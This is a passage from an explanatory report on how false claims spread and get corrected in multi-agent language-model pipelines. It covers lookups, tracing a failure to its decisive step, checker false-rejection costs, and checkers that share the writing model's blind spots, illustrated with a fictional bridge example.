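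This method works best at stopping a false premise from surviving, because it can block the premise as soon as it contradicts something confirmed. The rust on Aldry Bridge and the engineering report don't contradict anything confirmed, so the fastest setting would label them uncertain and pass them on. Only a lookup could expose them. If the false date entered the graph as confirmed, the five years would follow from it and count as supported.

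The researchers built the knowledge base for the lookups themselves, so the results show how well the method works when a reference is likely to contain the answer. Many companies could not count on having such a reference.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late correction is harder. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the models had already produced 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of text containing the error. Later correction therefore leaves more text to repair, but this number rises almost automatically with time and does not show that late corrections fail.

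Jamshidi combined claim checks with rules that reduce the influence of unreliable models or isolate them, and the hallucination rate fell from 0.118 to 0.072. A formula decided which messages got through in that experiment, so some of the improvement may come from the formula rather than from how models respond.

### Finding the step that went wrong

When an error reaches the final report, a developer can try to trace it to its source. *DCFA* (2026) calls this source the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure.

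*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this task, using 693 records of multi-step work, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step 41 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for random guessing. Human annotators agreed on the step in 78 per cent of cases before discussing their answers. The researchers had removed the records on which four models fully agreed, so ordinary cases may be easier.

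When a user had supplied wrong information, which is close to a false premise, the five commercial models found the faulty step 48 per cent of the time on average, compared with only 12 per cent for errors in the use of tools such as search or calculators. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40 per cent on records of up to five steps to 24 per cent on those of eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 33 to 43 per cent but more than tripled the number of tokens.

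Newer methods for tracing a failure to its source are faster, but the task is still difficult. Zhu (2026) reports that *StepFinder* takes 79 per cent less time than the fastest method based on a language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that methods identify the responsible model much more often than the exact step. Better test data may help. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs in which the responsible step is known, because each was made by inserting one error into a successful run and was kept only if it then failed.

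Tracing suits survival and derived errors, which share a single origin. In the bridge example, it would lead back to the note. Later models added the rust and the engineering report, so those would need separate tracing. Someone also has to notice that the report is wrong before tracing can begin.

### What checking costs

Every checker rejects some true claims. For example, a checker might catch 80 per cent of false claims but also reject 5 per cent of true ones. These mistaken rejections matter more when false claims are rare.

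| In a text of 1,000 claims | False claims removed | True claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 are false | 80 | 45 |
| 20 are false | 16 | 49 |

In the second text, the checker deletes three true claims for every false one. Sending doubtful claims back for checking avoids some of this loss but takes longer. Removing a false claim can also leave a gap, as when a model in the financial pipeline dropped a wrong figure without adding the right one.

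The extra computation is easier to justify for a medical report than for a meeting summary. Xie and colleagues' strict setting used nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest one but raised the share of clean outputs by only five percentage points. Looking up only the claims made by the most influential models gave most of that gain for about half the tokens.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

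A checker trained on much the same text as the writing model may accept the same falsehoods. Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed a correcting model on the busiest or most suspicious connections between agents, which improved task success under attack by about 10 per cent. But they defined misinformation as content that contradicts a language model's existing knowledge, so their test leaves out falsehoods on subjects where the checker's knowledge is missing or wrong.

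Programs with fixed rules can avoid some of these blind spots. In a part of Chen and colleagues' experiment that included misleading messages meant to change the decision, the program caught 79 per cent of bad decisions, while a model given the same information caught 59 per cent. The program also raised fewer false alarms. However, such a program can apply only the rules written for it, and in this experiment a model wrote them.

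A stronger safeguard is to give the checker the original source, so that it can compare the report with the source and doesn't need to know anything about Aldry Bridge. It could spot a changed date, and it would notice that the source mentions neither rust nor an engineering report. The checker may still misread what it compares. In a small test by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged a fifth of unsupported claims to be supported, while a much smaller program built to compare sentences made that mistake with 2 per cent. But the smaller program also recognised only four of the eight supported claims, a count inferred from the published percentages.

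Sometimes no suitable source exists. Nobody may have recorded why a company's costs rose, and in Yan and colleagues' stories about the turnip, the only evidence was conflicting testimony. With recirculated text, the apparent source may be another model's article. In these cases a checker can mark a claim as unsupported but cannot determine whether it is false.

The false premise can also begin in the source. A checker that compared the final report on Aldry Bridge with the original note would reject the claims about the rust and the engineering report but approve the wrong closing date. To correct the date, someone would have to ask the county when the bridge closed.
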